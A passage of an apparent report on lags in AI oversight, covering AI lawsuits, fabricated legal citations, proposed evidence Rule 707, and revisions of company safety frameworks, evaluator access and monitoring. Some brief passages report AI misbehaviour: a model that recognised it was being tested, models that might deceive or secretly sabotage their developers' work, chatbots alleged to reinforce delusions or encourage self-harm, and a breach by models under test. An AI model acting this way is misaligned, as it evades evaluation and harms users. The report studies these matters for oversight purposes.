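The first ruling came 7 to 15 months after filing in the five cases that had one. In all of them except Bartz, that ruling decided only whether claims could continue, so the judge had learned little about the technology by then. The three rulings on the main question took 10, 34 and 57 months. The Ross appeal added more than 19 months, although the trial judge had allowed it before the rest of the case was over.

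The next table shows how old the technology was when the court ruled on the main question, or at the first ruling if there was no other. If a suit covers several versions of a product, the table uses the first version.

| Case | Model at issue | Age at the ruling | Newer generations by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ross | A legal search engine | Off the market for four years | None |
| Getty | Stable Diffusion 1 | 38 months | 4 (versions 2, XL, 3 and 3.5) |
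| New York Times | GPT-3.5, the first ChatGPT model | 28 months | 3 (GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4.5) |
| Bartz | The first Claude | 27 months | 3 (Claude 2, 3 and 4) |
| Garcia | Character.AI's chatbot | 15 months after the last chat | Unclear |
| Raine | GPT-4o | 15 months when the suit was filed | 1 (GPT-5) |

At METR's earlier doubling time of seven months, the length of tasks that the best models could complete grew about 14-fold in the 27 months between the release of the first Claude and the Bartz ruling. This growth hardly matters for copyright, because whether a company may copy a book does not depend on how well its model can program. It is more relevant to cases about a chatbot's behaviour. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, less than six months after Adam Raine's parents sued, so any later order to redesign that model would have come too late for most users.

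Companies sometimes change their products long before a ruling. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, a month after the Raine suit. In October 2025, Character.AI announced it would bar users under 18 from open-ended chats with its characters. The lawsuits probably contributed, but regulators and legislators were also pressuring both companies at the time.

Six prominent cases can't show how long AI litigation usually takes. Large companies can afford to fight for years, while many smaller disputes end in a private payment or go to arbitration, which often leaves no public record. In *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (1984), George Priest and Benjamin Klein argued that parties tend to settle when they can predict the outcome, so the disputes that reach judgment are unusually uncertain. The dates also don't show how well the judges understood the models, or whether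 other companies changed anything because of a ruling.

### Invented citations

Courts acted much faster on a problem that affected their own work. On 1 March 2023, lawyers suing the airline Avianca filed a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. Two weeks later, the airline's lawyers reported that they could not find the cases. The story reached the national press at the end of May, and within a week Judge Brantley Starr in Texas issued a standing order requiring lawyers who appeared before him to certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a person had checked what it wrote. Judges in other courts issued similar orders in early June. These orders came before the judge in the original case, Mata v. Avianca, fined the lawyers on 22 June.

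The first standing order came three months after the brief. A judge can write such an order without a public draft or a vote, but it applies only in that judge's courtroom. The federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi proposed a similar certification rule for its whole court in November 2023. It dropped the proposal in June 2024 after lawyers objected, partly because existing rules already made them responsible for what they filed.

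Invented citations have not become rarer since then. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about them. Willison (2025), a software developer who had hoped the publicity would "inoculate" lawyers, reported the database's size in May 2025. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026) and the legal software company Vaquill (2026) give later counts.

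| Date | Decisions in the database | Added per day since the previous count |
|---|---|---|
| 25 May 2025 | 116 | – |
| 29 December 2025 | 712 | 2.7 |
| 4 June 2026 | 1,545 | 5.3 |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 | 5.0 |

The rate roughly doubled at the start of 2026 and has since stayed at about five a day. In Britain the number may still be rising. Barrister Matthew Lee's *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations* (2026) listed 76 confirmed or suspected cases on 3 September, and his *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) reached 100 eight weeks later.

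These figures count decisions, not fake citations. Charlotin, quoted in beSpacific's *AI Hallucination Cases*, warns that the full number is "necessarily wider". The figures rise if judges check more often or write about the problem more readily, and fall if judges get used to it and stop mentioning it. AI use has also grown. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates used AI at work in 2026, up from 80% a year earlier. The share of AI-assisted filings with invented cases may therefore have fallen even though the total has not.

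Hicks also reports that most of the decisions involve people representing themselves. A standing order has less effect on them, because many will never have read it and they have no professional licence to lose. Judges quickly learned how to deal with careless lawyers, but lawyers are the smaller part of the problem. Some courts have since gone further. *Handling Hallucinations* (UNC Law Library, 2026) mentions a change to one state's court rules that requires filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist.

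### Proposed Rule 707

The Federal Rules of Evidence govern what a jury may hear in federal court. If an expert witness relies on an AI tool, Rule 702 requires the judge to check that the method is reliable. The rule less clearly applies when a witness merely "pressed the button" on a facial recognition program and presents the result. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) reports law professor Jeffrey Bellin's point that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was guilty. Proposed Rule 707 would apply Rule 702's reliability tests to such evidence even when no expert testifies.

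The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, made up mostly of judges and practising lawyers, began looking into AI in 2023. Its papers included an early draft of a rule by November 2024. *Request for Comments on Proposed Amendments to Federal Rules and Forms* (Bates, 2025) published the proposal on 15 August 2025 and gave the public six months to respond. On 7 May 2026 the committee rewrote the rule and decided not to send it forward. A week later, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect. On that estimate, the rule would take effect in 2029 at the earliest, at least six years after the work began, compared with three months for the first standing order.

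The committee spent much of that time gathering conflicting comments on the proposal. It received more than 70 in writing, according to the law firm Baker Botts. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) summarises them for the judges who supervise the committee. A few commenters thought there was no problem to solve yet, while the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar said the problem was already occurring, especially in criminal cases. Others disagreed about whether AI evidence should ever be admissible without an expert to explain it. The Justice Department had already cast the only vote against the proposal in 2025, according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*.

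The comments improved the text. Most of them called the phrase "machine-generated" too broad, a problem already visible in the notes by the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2024), which had to explain that the rule was not aimed at thermometers or spreadsheet averages. The new draft refers to artificial intelligence, requires advance notice to the other side, and normally requires an expert. If the first version had taken effect quickly, it might have caused years of argument about ordinary software.

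For deepfakes (convincing AI fakes of recordings or images), the committee is instead drafting a rule to keep in reserve until there is enough evidence that courts need it. Under the draft, a party who claims a recording is an AI fake must first produce evidence for the claim. The other side must then show that the recording is more likely than not authentic. Furman's reason for the plan is that technology develops quickly while "the rule-making process is slow".

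Having the text ready saves only the drafting time. A rule still has to go through public comment, the supervising committee, the Judicial Conference, the Supreme Court and Congress. Amendments published in August 2025 can take effect in December 2027 at the earliest. That is 27 months, or almost seven doublings at a doubling time of four months. To have a rule in force by the time deepfakes became common in court, the committee would have to publish it well before then.

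It is also unclear what would count as enough evidence. The Federal Judicial Center, the courts' research agency, surveyed federal judges in January 2026, and 15 of the 931 who replied (less than 2%) had seen a party challenge a recording or image as a deepfake. But judges could report only the fakes that somebody had challenged. Brinsa writes that at the committee's October meeting, OpenAI's policy counsel, Shira Anderson, said she did not expect there would ever be a scientific method for detecting AI images. If she is right, challenges could stay rare while successful fakes became more common. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the AI project.

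### Settlement and bankruptcy

Many cases end before a court has made any rule that others must follow. In Bartz, Judge William Alsup ruled that training on books could be lawful "fair use", but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic then faced a trial over millions of pirated files and settled for $1.5 billion within eleven weeks. No appeal court reviewed either half of the ruling, which left the legal question about training to later cases. The settlement still required Anthropic to destroy the pirated files, and it showed other developers what piracy might cost.

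In May 2025 a judge allowed most of Megan Garcia's claims over her son's death to continue. A jury would have had to decide whether Character.AI's chatbot was defective and contributed to his death. The parties settled on undisclosed terms in January 2026, before trial, so designers of other companion chatbots still don't know which features a jury would consider negligent.

On 12 October 2026 the chatbot's maker, Character Technologies, filed for bankruptcy in Delaware. It blamed high costs "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement", according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports that the company had more than $50 million in debt and planned an auction with an opening bid of $20 million from Disney. In early December the company announced a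 winning bid of over $32 million, which still needed the court's approval.

When a company files for bankruptcy in the US, most private lawsuits against it automatically halt. People who say the company harmed them become creditors, and the court's main task is to divide the remaining money among them. The court may estimate what a claim is worth without a full trial on whether the product was defective. A buyer can often acquire the assets free of earlier claims, so the product may continue under a new owner even though no court has decided who was at fault. Startups are especially likely to escape a ruling this way, because they release new kinds of product early and have little money to pay damages.

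Bankruptcy can still change how a product works. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that two days after the filing, a coalition of state attorneys general, the states' chief lawyers, told the court that any sale must address "outstanding regulatory, safety, and privacy issues". Their notice reserves the right to object formally but is not itself a formal objection. If the court attaches safety conditions to a sale, they will bind the new owner but no other chatbot company.

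### Eight states against OpenAI

On the day of that notice, 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own state courts. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), the states accuse the company of designing ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and of misleading consumers about its safety. They allege that ChatGPT reinforces delusions, gives dangerous medical advice and has encouraged some users to harm themselves or others. OpenAI replied that it already has parental controls, break reminders and other protections for young users.

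State suits avoid some weaknesses of private suits. A grieving family may need the money or want the case to end, but an attorney general can hold out for changes that protect every user in the state. Settlements with states are usually public, so other companies can see which changes OpenAI accepts. The states rely on general consumer protection laws, as the FCA did with lenders, so they do not have to wait for AI laws.

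The eight states' lawsuits against OpenAI will probably take years to resolve. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) compares them with the litigation that 42 attorneys general brought against Meta in 2023. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports that Meta had agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety by the time the states sued OpenAI. If the new suits also take about three years, they will end in late 2029. Eight separate courts may also reach different conclusions about the same product.

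Some of the states want courts to restrict the development of self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that the models are aligned with human values. A judge who granted this would later have to decide whether OpenAI had met the condition, and there is no accepted test for alignment.

### Do old doctrines need updating?

One answer to these delays is that the most important legal rules do not need to change. Negligence law requires reasonable care, and what is reasonable depends partly on the available technology. In The T.J. Hooper (1932), an American appeals court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court held that a whole industry could be too slow to adopt a precaution. The court did not need a statute about radios to reach that decision, and a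 court today could similarly find that a chatbot maker should have used a safeguard that became available only last year.

The appeal ruling in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (2026) supports this view. Ross had used Thomson Reuters' summaries of legal points to train a competing search engine. Judge Montgomery-Reeves called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case" and decided it on originality and fair use, as courts have done for earlier technologies. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the judges misapplied copyright law, not that the law was out of date. The ruling is weaker evidence about chatbots, because Ross's system only retrieved passages from existing court opinions and wrote nothing new.

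Even when a doctrine is old, judges need time to decide how it applies. In Garcia, the judge had to consider whether product liability law covers a chatbot app and whether the chatbot's words are protected speech. She let the claims about the app's design continue and was not prepared to treat its output as speech at that stage. The parties settled, so no appeal court has confirmed either point in that case.

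The larger difficulty is proof. In Ross, the trial judge compared 2,830 of the publisher's summaries with the training questions and the original court opinions, and found clear copying in 2,243 of them. Nobody could do that by hand for the millions of books in Bartz. Getty dropped its main claim about training during the London trial because it could not show that the training had taken place in the UK. To win a negligence case, a family has to show what a careful developer would have done and that this would have prevented the harm. That usually requires experts and the company's internal test results, which the family would have few ways to get without suing.

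The rules of evidence may also need new wording before an old doctrine can cover AI. The hearsay rule generally stops witnesses from repeating in court what somebody else told them, and Bellin wants to extend it to the output of AI systems. Furman's committee doubts that the current rule applies, because the rule's remedy is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine a program. Bellin's extension would use a familiar framework but would still have to go through the same slow process as Rule 707.

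Obtaining evidence can take longer than arguing about legal doctrine. The New York Times and other publishers wanted to examine ChatGPT conversations for copies of their articles, and OpenAI objected that this would invade its users' privacy. In January 2026, two years after the Times sued, the two sides were still arguing over the records when a judge upheld an order requiring OpenAI to hand over 20 million chat logs with identifying details removed.

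## Company safety teams: revision histories and time to test

A company's own safety team could in principle have the shortest lags of any oversight institution, because it can read chat logs without a court order, test a model months before release, and works for the people who can delay that release. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were the first three developers to adopt safety frameworks, and they date every version. Most of the evidence on whether their testing or safeguards changed along with the frameworks comes from the companies themselves.

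### Twelve revisions

The three frameworks have a similar design but use different names for their levels. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model with "High" capability needs safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability needs them during development as well. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels. The third level, ASL-3, is meant for models that could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons.

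The table lists the versions each company published. The sources are the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the version list in Google DeepMind's *The Frontier Safety Framework* (FSF), and OpenAI's two Preparedness Frameworks (PF). OpenAI (2023) called the first PF a "living document". A leading model here is one more capable than any the company had announced before.

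| Version | Date | Leading models since the last version | Main change and stated reason | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSP 1.0 | 19 Sep 2023 | – | First version | – |
| RSP 2.0 | 15 Oct 2024 | Claude 2.1, Claude 3, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Full tests every six months instead of three, because teams were rushing | Response to testing; loosened |
| RSP 2.1 | 31 Mar 2025 | Upgraded 3.5 Sonnet, 3.7 Sonnet | More detailed thresholds, to clarify when a model needs more than ASL-3 | Clarification |
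| RSP 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | None | ASL-3 security no longer covers sophisticated insiders, whom Anthropic considered a minor part of the risk | Loosened |
| RSP 3.0 | 24 Feb 2026 | Claude 4, Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 | Separates Anthropic's own plans from advice to the industry, because one company cannot control the total risk | Loosened; added duties |
| RSP 3.1 | 2 Apr 2026 | None | Rewords the AI research threshold, which readers had found ambiguous | Clarification |
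| RSP 3.2 | 29 Apr 2026 | Mythos Preview | Gives Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust a say over outside reviews; no reason given | Added duty |
| RSP 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | None | Redefines the threshold for novel weapons, to fit the threat better | Clarification |
| RSP 3.4 | 8 Jul 2026 | Fable 5 | Rewords the AI research threshold again; fewer staff must receive unredacted reports, for secrecy | Clarification; loosened |
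| PF beta | 18 Dec 2023 | – | First version | – |
| PF 2 | 15 Apr 2025 | GPT-4o, o1-preview, o1, GPT-4.5 | Drops persuasion, which did not fit the new criteria for severe harm | Loosened; clarification |
| FSF 1.0 | 17 May 2024 | – | First version | – |
| FSF 2.0 | 4 Feb 2025 | Gemini 2.0 | Adds measures against models that might deceive people | Added duty |
| FSF 3.0 | 22 Sep 2025 | Gemini 2.5 | Adds harmful manipulation; sharper definitions, to single out the gravest threats | Added duty; clarification |
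| FSF 3.1 | 17 Apr 2026 | Gemini 3, Gemini 3.1 | Adds "Tracked Capability Levels" and stricter security | Added duty |

Only RSP 2.0 is clearly a response to experience with testing, and no particular incident appears in the published reasons for any revision. Several revisions added duties rather than clarifying or loosening commitments.

Even RSP 2.0 is hard to classify. In 2024 Anthropic finished one round of tests three days after the three-month limit, and Anthropic (2026) says on its policy page that the delay allowed better work. The company then extended the interval to six months. It also dropped the requirement for a fixed safety margin between current models and a dangerous threshold, because its methods could not predict capabilities that precisely. Anthropic had learned that hurried tests can miss abilities. But with a doubling time of seven months, the length of tasks models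 can complete grows 1.3-fold in three months and 1.8-fold in six, so the company accepted older evidence in order to improve its quality.

RSP 3.0 changed more. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic had originally committed to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. The new version commits Anthropic to delay only in certain situations, such as when it has a clear lead or all its relevant competitors have strong safeguards. Anthropic argues that if careful companies paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. Anthropic (2026) presented the rewrite as a way to keep what had worked and increase transparency. The new policy introduced regular Risk Reports on all the company's models, with outside review of some of them.

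OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) also allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In the same update, OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework, arguing that it did not fit the criteria for severe harm. Mowshowitz called this argument "entirely unpersuasive" in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. Another review, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, praised the clearer structure and the attention to misaligned models inside the company, but found that the text "isn't much of a commitment" because it did not specify how sure OpenAI had to be that a safeguard worked.

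Five months later Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its framework. The two companies had access to much the same research but moved in opposite directions on closely related risks, so the evidence alone can hardly explain both decisions. Google has mostly added risks before they caused problems. For example, Semafor's *Google releases new AI safety framework* (2025) described deceptive models, a risk covered in version 2.0, as a theoretical danger. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of the latest version, considers it an improvement but notes that Google still relies on its own judgment, with little external accountability.

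### Revisions compared with releases

| Company | Median days between revisions | Median days between full new versions | Median days between leading models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 44 | 445 | 75 |
| OpenAI | 484 | 484 | 84 |
| Google DeepMind | 230 | 247 | 171 |

The model intervals cover November 2023 to June 2026 for Anthropic, May 2024 to December 2025 for OpenAI, and February 2024 to February 2026 for Google. Across all three companies, the median gap is 187 days between framework revisions and 90 days between leading models, so about two leading models typically come out between revisions.

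Anthropic appears to revise its safety policy faster than it releases models, but only because it published four small updates within 134 days of RSP 3.0. Each full rewrite took more than a year. OpenAI's figure is based on a single interval between versions and excludes the time since the latest one. On 1 September 2026, 504 days after publishing its April 2025 Preparedness Framework, the company still used it to assess GPT-6 Astra. In May, OpenAI (2026) issued a separate Frontier Governance Framework explaining how its practices meet new laws in California and the EU, but it kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation.

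Counting revisions is a poor way to measure learning because it can understate or overstate how much has occurred. OpenAI tightened monitoring and containment within weeks of a security breach in July 2026 without revising its framework. The company promised to update the text in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes safeguards at each stage from research to release, again outside the framework. A count of versions would miss these changes but include Anthropic's four small updates as four rounds of learning.

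### How long testers get

OpenAI spent about six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company was giving some staff and outside testers only days to test new models. OpenAI's framework update that month described a growing set of automated tests that could keep up with more frequent releases. Automation makes some tests much quicker, but people still have to read odd results and find out what caused them.

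Outside testers have since had more than a few days, at least in the cases they describe. METR had about three weeks with OpenAI's o3 before its release and about four with GPT-5. METR needs at least one to two weeks for a standard evaluation, so it had enough time to run existing tests but not to build new ones.

Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests models for deception and hidden goals, had less time with Claude Opus 4.6. It received an early version on 24 January 2026, 12 days before the release. The model often remarked that it was probably being tested, so its good behaviour in the tests was weak evidence of how it would behave elsewhere. Apollo concluded that it would need substantial new experiments and gave no formal assessment. More time would have helped only if Apollo had used it to design those experiments.

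Anthropic released a model about every four weeks in the first seven months of 2026. If an outside team needs one to two weeks to test each model, Anthropic alone would take up roughly 25% to 50% of the team's time. Three companies at that pace would take up 75% to 150%, and as in any queue, delays become long well before the total reaches 100%.

Companies can reduce the load by testing only some models in full. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 says that the model does not advance the company's capability frontier, and Anthropic similarly compared Claude Opus 5 with Fable 5. This approach saves time if the stronger model is at least as dangerous in every respect. That assumption needs checking, because Sonnet 5's alignment risk, though still very low, was higher than that of earlier Sonnet models.

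Testers and companies are also moving towards assessments that do not depend on a release date. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes a plan to assess each company periodically rather than focus on single models, although METR also tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max before its release that month. Anthropic's Risk Reports cover everything the company has at a given date. Without a release deadline, reviewers have time to look at monitoring and internal use, which short model tests mostly miss.

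Risk Reports can be out of date by the time outside reviewers comment on them. Under RSP 3.4, a Risk Report may describe the company as it was up to 30 days before publication, and outside reviewers have 30 days to comment after they receive it. If they receive it around the publication date, their comments may concern models and safeguards from two months earlier. That delay is slightly longer than the 53 days between record-setting models on Epoch AI's list.

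### Late system cards and tests that stopped working

A company may finish its tests on time but publish the results late. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in experimental form on 25 March 2025 and published its model card, the equivalent of a system card, about three weeks later. OpenAI took 23 days to publish a system card for Deep Research, an agent that writes reports from web sources, and xAI took six weeks for Grok 4. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model.

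During those weeks the public could use the models but could not read how the companies had tested them. The testing may still have been done on time, since a company can withhold a finished report. Prompt publication does not prove that the testing was thorough, either. Anthropic dated its Opus 5 system card 24 July 2026, the day of the release, and had published cards for Sonnet 5 and Fable 5 in the preceding seven weeks. Anyone who wanted to check the results of one card before the next appeared would have had to work quickly.

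Tests can also stop being useful. When Anthropic assessed Opus 4.6 in early 2026, the model scored so high on most automated tests of AI research ability that the company could no longer use them to rule out the next threshold. Anthropic planned to drop these tests and relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought the model could soon replace an entry-level researcher. The company conceded on its policy page that ruling out the threshold was becoming harder and required judgments "more subjective than we would like".

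A survey takes less time than building a new test, so it keeps the assessment lag short. But the respondents worked for the company that wanted to release the model, and other researchers could not repeat their judgment as they could repeat a test. In RSP 2.0, Anthropic had already stopped requiring its board to approve tests in advance, because the best tests changed too often. That removed a step from each update, along with a check on which tests the staff chose.

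### Safeguards before proof

Anthropic applied ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, although it had not established that the model had crossed the threshold that required them. In July 2025, OpenAI similarly treated ChatGPT agent as High capability in biology without definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm.

The example with the most precise dates is Astra. On the evening of 6 August 2026, after a few days of striking test results, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had Critical hacking ability. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It also extended its monitoring, which already covered training and evaluation, to every use of Astra with tools. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, reported that further tests had confirmed that Astra had reached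 the Critical threshold. If OpenAI had waited for that confirmation, the extra monitoring would have started up to 25 days later.

OpenAI took about a day to get from conclusion to decision, far less time than any public body. It had agreed beforehand on what Critical meant and which safeguards it required, so its staff did not have to negotiate a response, and they needed no outside agreement. However, the dates are OpenAI's own, and the company does not give a comparable start date for the assessment, such as the day somebody first suspected that Astra was this capable.

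Acting early takes computing power and time, and can block harmless requests. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. Anthropic says it spent the "past few months" improving safeguards before releasing Fable 5 to the public in June 2026, 63 days after it announced the restricted Mythos Preview. Even then, Anthropic expected the filters to block some harmless requests and planned to refine them after launch. It offered Mythos 5, the same model without some of these filters, to a small number of trusted partners. This let the company keep cautious filters for most users while it collected evidence about where they were too strict.

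### Learning or loosening?

One common reading of this record is that frequent revision is a sign of fast learning. The companies wrote their first frameworks before anyone had tested such models, and many details turned out to be wrong. A team that can correct a badly worded threshold in five weeks is much better placed than a standards committee that reviews its text every five years.

The other interpretation is that companies change their safety standards to fit their products. A voluntary framework binds a company only until the company changes it, and changing it is easier than delaying a launch. OpenAI published its second framework one day before releasing o3. Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard eight days before releasing Opus 4, the first model covered by that standard.

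Four of Anthropic's seven revisions from RSP 2.0 to RSP 3.3 came in the two weeks before the launch of a new leading model. If the dates had been random, one or two would have. The pattern is suggestive, though seven revisions are few and the two-week window is arbitrary. It also fits both readings, because in the weeks before a launch staff apply the rules to a real model and find out which are unclear and which are inconvenient.

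Anthropic has repeatedly redefined its threshold for automated AI research as its models approached it. On 10 February 2026, the company wrote that it was becoming difficult to rule out that its models had crossed the threshold then in force. Two weeks later it replaced the whole policy, and it reworded the new threshold in April and again in July. The company would now consider the threshold crossed if models could replace all its research staff at a competitive cost, or if AI progress ran at double the earlier rate for reasons plausibly linked to automation. In July it clarified that steady or slowing progress would not count, even if AI tools were making progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise be.

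In October, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, which is roughly at that threshold. Whether Anthropic has crossed it may depend on which past period serves as the baseline and how much of the acceleration comes from automation. Anthropic's explanation, that the concept is hard to turn into a measurable rule, is plausible because METR's own estimates vary so much with the method. But a company that defines the threshold, measures its distance from it and faces the consequences of crossing it has a strong interest in a favourable definition.

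There is also good evidence of learning. Although Anthropic was uncertain in February whether Opus 4.6 had crossed the threshold, it published a sabotage risk report for the model, as it had promised to do for each clearly more capable model. These reports cover the danger that a model might secretly undermine the company's work. Anthropic later let METR review its Risk Report, and METR publicly disagreed about whether Anthropic's models had crossed the early-warning threshold. A company that only wanted easier rules would have had little reason to invite such a review. RSP 3.2 went further by giving the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to be independent of Anthropic's investors, the power to approve the reviewers.

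The most useful test of a revision is whether the company would have broken the old rule without it. For RSP 2.2, that depends on whether Anthropic could have protected Opus 4 against sophisticated insiders in May 2025. If it could have, the revision only corrected an unnecessary requirement, as Anthropic argues; if not, the revision avoided a breach of the rule or a delay. Readers can't tell which from the changelog, but an outside reviewer with access to the security records could. The annual compliance reviews promised in RSP 3.4 would be more informative if they covered the previous version of each changed rule.

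On this evidence, RSP 2.0 and the recent clarifications look mostly like learning, though several of them also gave Anthropic more discretion. RSP 3.0 is better described as a decision to stop promising what Anthropic no longer expected to deliver alone. Such a decision can be honest and still leave the public with a weaker guarantee. OpenAI's clause about rivals has a similar effect, because it lets OpenAI change its standard in response to a competitor's behaviour even if no one has learned anything new about the risk.

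Who carries out a framework also matters. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team the month before. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). A reorganisation makes it harder for outsiders to know whom to ask, though it need not weaken testing.

### The October 2026 dismissals

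At the end of September 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety staff: researchers Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, and program manager Jasmine Wang. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the July breach. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently.

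OpenAI says the three mishandled confidential information. In a statement on 9 October, quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers* (2026), it said a "thorough investigation" had found violations of clear policies. It told Forlini there had been a pattern of misconduct, and did not link the dismissals to METR or the breach. It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI has not published the details, which an employer may have legitimate reasons to keep private.

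The three reject this account, and each describes a different reason for being fired. Korbak says OpenAI told him, only verbally, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He replies that "talking to METR was my job". Wang says the company cited her access to an executive's email. She says OpenAI gave her that access for recruiting, and that she had asked IT to remove it once she no longer needed it. Balesni believes the company fired them for putting safety above its near-term interests. In their joint letter, they write that Balesni took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material with other companies. They also deny leaking to The Information concerns about monitoring Astra.

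Nothing published so far settles who is right. Even if OpenAI had good grounds to dismiss all three, the dismissals could make their former colleagues more cautious. An employee who sees METR's main contact lose his job, and does not know which rule he broke, may start asking a lawyer before answering an evaluator's questions. Each legal check adds to the assessment lag, and some questions may never be answered. The three also fear that OpenAI will use their case to end METR's work or restrict what outside auditors can see.

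Outside evaluators depend heavily on such contacts because their visits are short. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three people worked at OpenAI's offices over a total of six days to make sense of a week of activity by many AI agents. They needed staff to show them where the records were and explain what they meant. METR reported that, except in the places it marked, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. A year earlier, OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's whole public report on GPT-5.

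Companies could reduce the risk to staff by writing down in advance what staff may tell an evaluator and who decides in doubtful cases. Anthropic lets outside reviewers publish their concerns if they leave out confidential information, and it promises to protect employees who report that the company has broken its own policy. Answering a reviewer's question is different from filing a complaint, so employees who do that would need a rule too. METR's next investigation of OpenAI will give some indication of whether access has narrowed, if METR again reports how many days it had and what the company removed.

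## Case reports: two events of 2026 followed through the institutions

When many institutions respond to the same event, some cannot start until another has finished. A regulator may need a company's incident report, and a standards agency may need an explanation of what went wrong before it can recommend anything. Enough dates are known for two events of 2026 to trace this sequence. They are the release of Anthropic's Mythos-class models, which were far better at hacking than earlier models, and a breach of another company's systems by OpenAI models under test. In both cases several institutions acted within days, but fewer learned anything that quickly.

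### Who got access to Mythos

On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public. It gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing to find and fix software weaknesses. UK AISI also had access and published its first results the following week.

The European Commission had to wait for access to Mythos. On 11 May, 34 days after the announcement, it welcomed OpenAI's plan to give it access to GPT-5.5 and asked Anthropic for something similar, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission has welcomed OpenAI’s intention to give it access to GPT-5.5* (2026). Its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, could not yet say which EU body would receive access. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that Anthropic had also declined to discuss Mythos with members of the European Parliament and ENISA, the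 EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports that Anthropic later offered ENISA access. According to The Next Web, the EU had sought the model for months before Anthropic agreed in June to share it.

The Commission got a promise of access 8 to 12 weeks after the announcement, long after UK AISI had published its results. This difference is weak evidence of how fast either body works, because UK AISI already had a testing arrangement with Anthropic, whereas the Commission had no power to demand access until 2 August, 117 days after the announcement. Regnier had said that the Commission would use this power to get Mythos if needed, which may have encouraged Anthropic to agree at least a month before it had to. While they waited, European officials could read the British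 results but not choose their own tests.

### Washington before the launch

On 5 May CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. They cover tests before and after release, including tests on classified systems, according to Digital Watch's *CAISI expands frontier AI testing with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI*. The agreements are weak evidence of a new practice, because CAISI had already completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, and said the agreements built on earlier partnerships. Outsiders lost one way to check on the testing later that month when, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the Commerce Department removed without explanation the section of its website that described the agreements.

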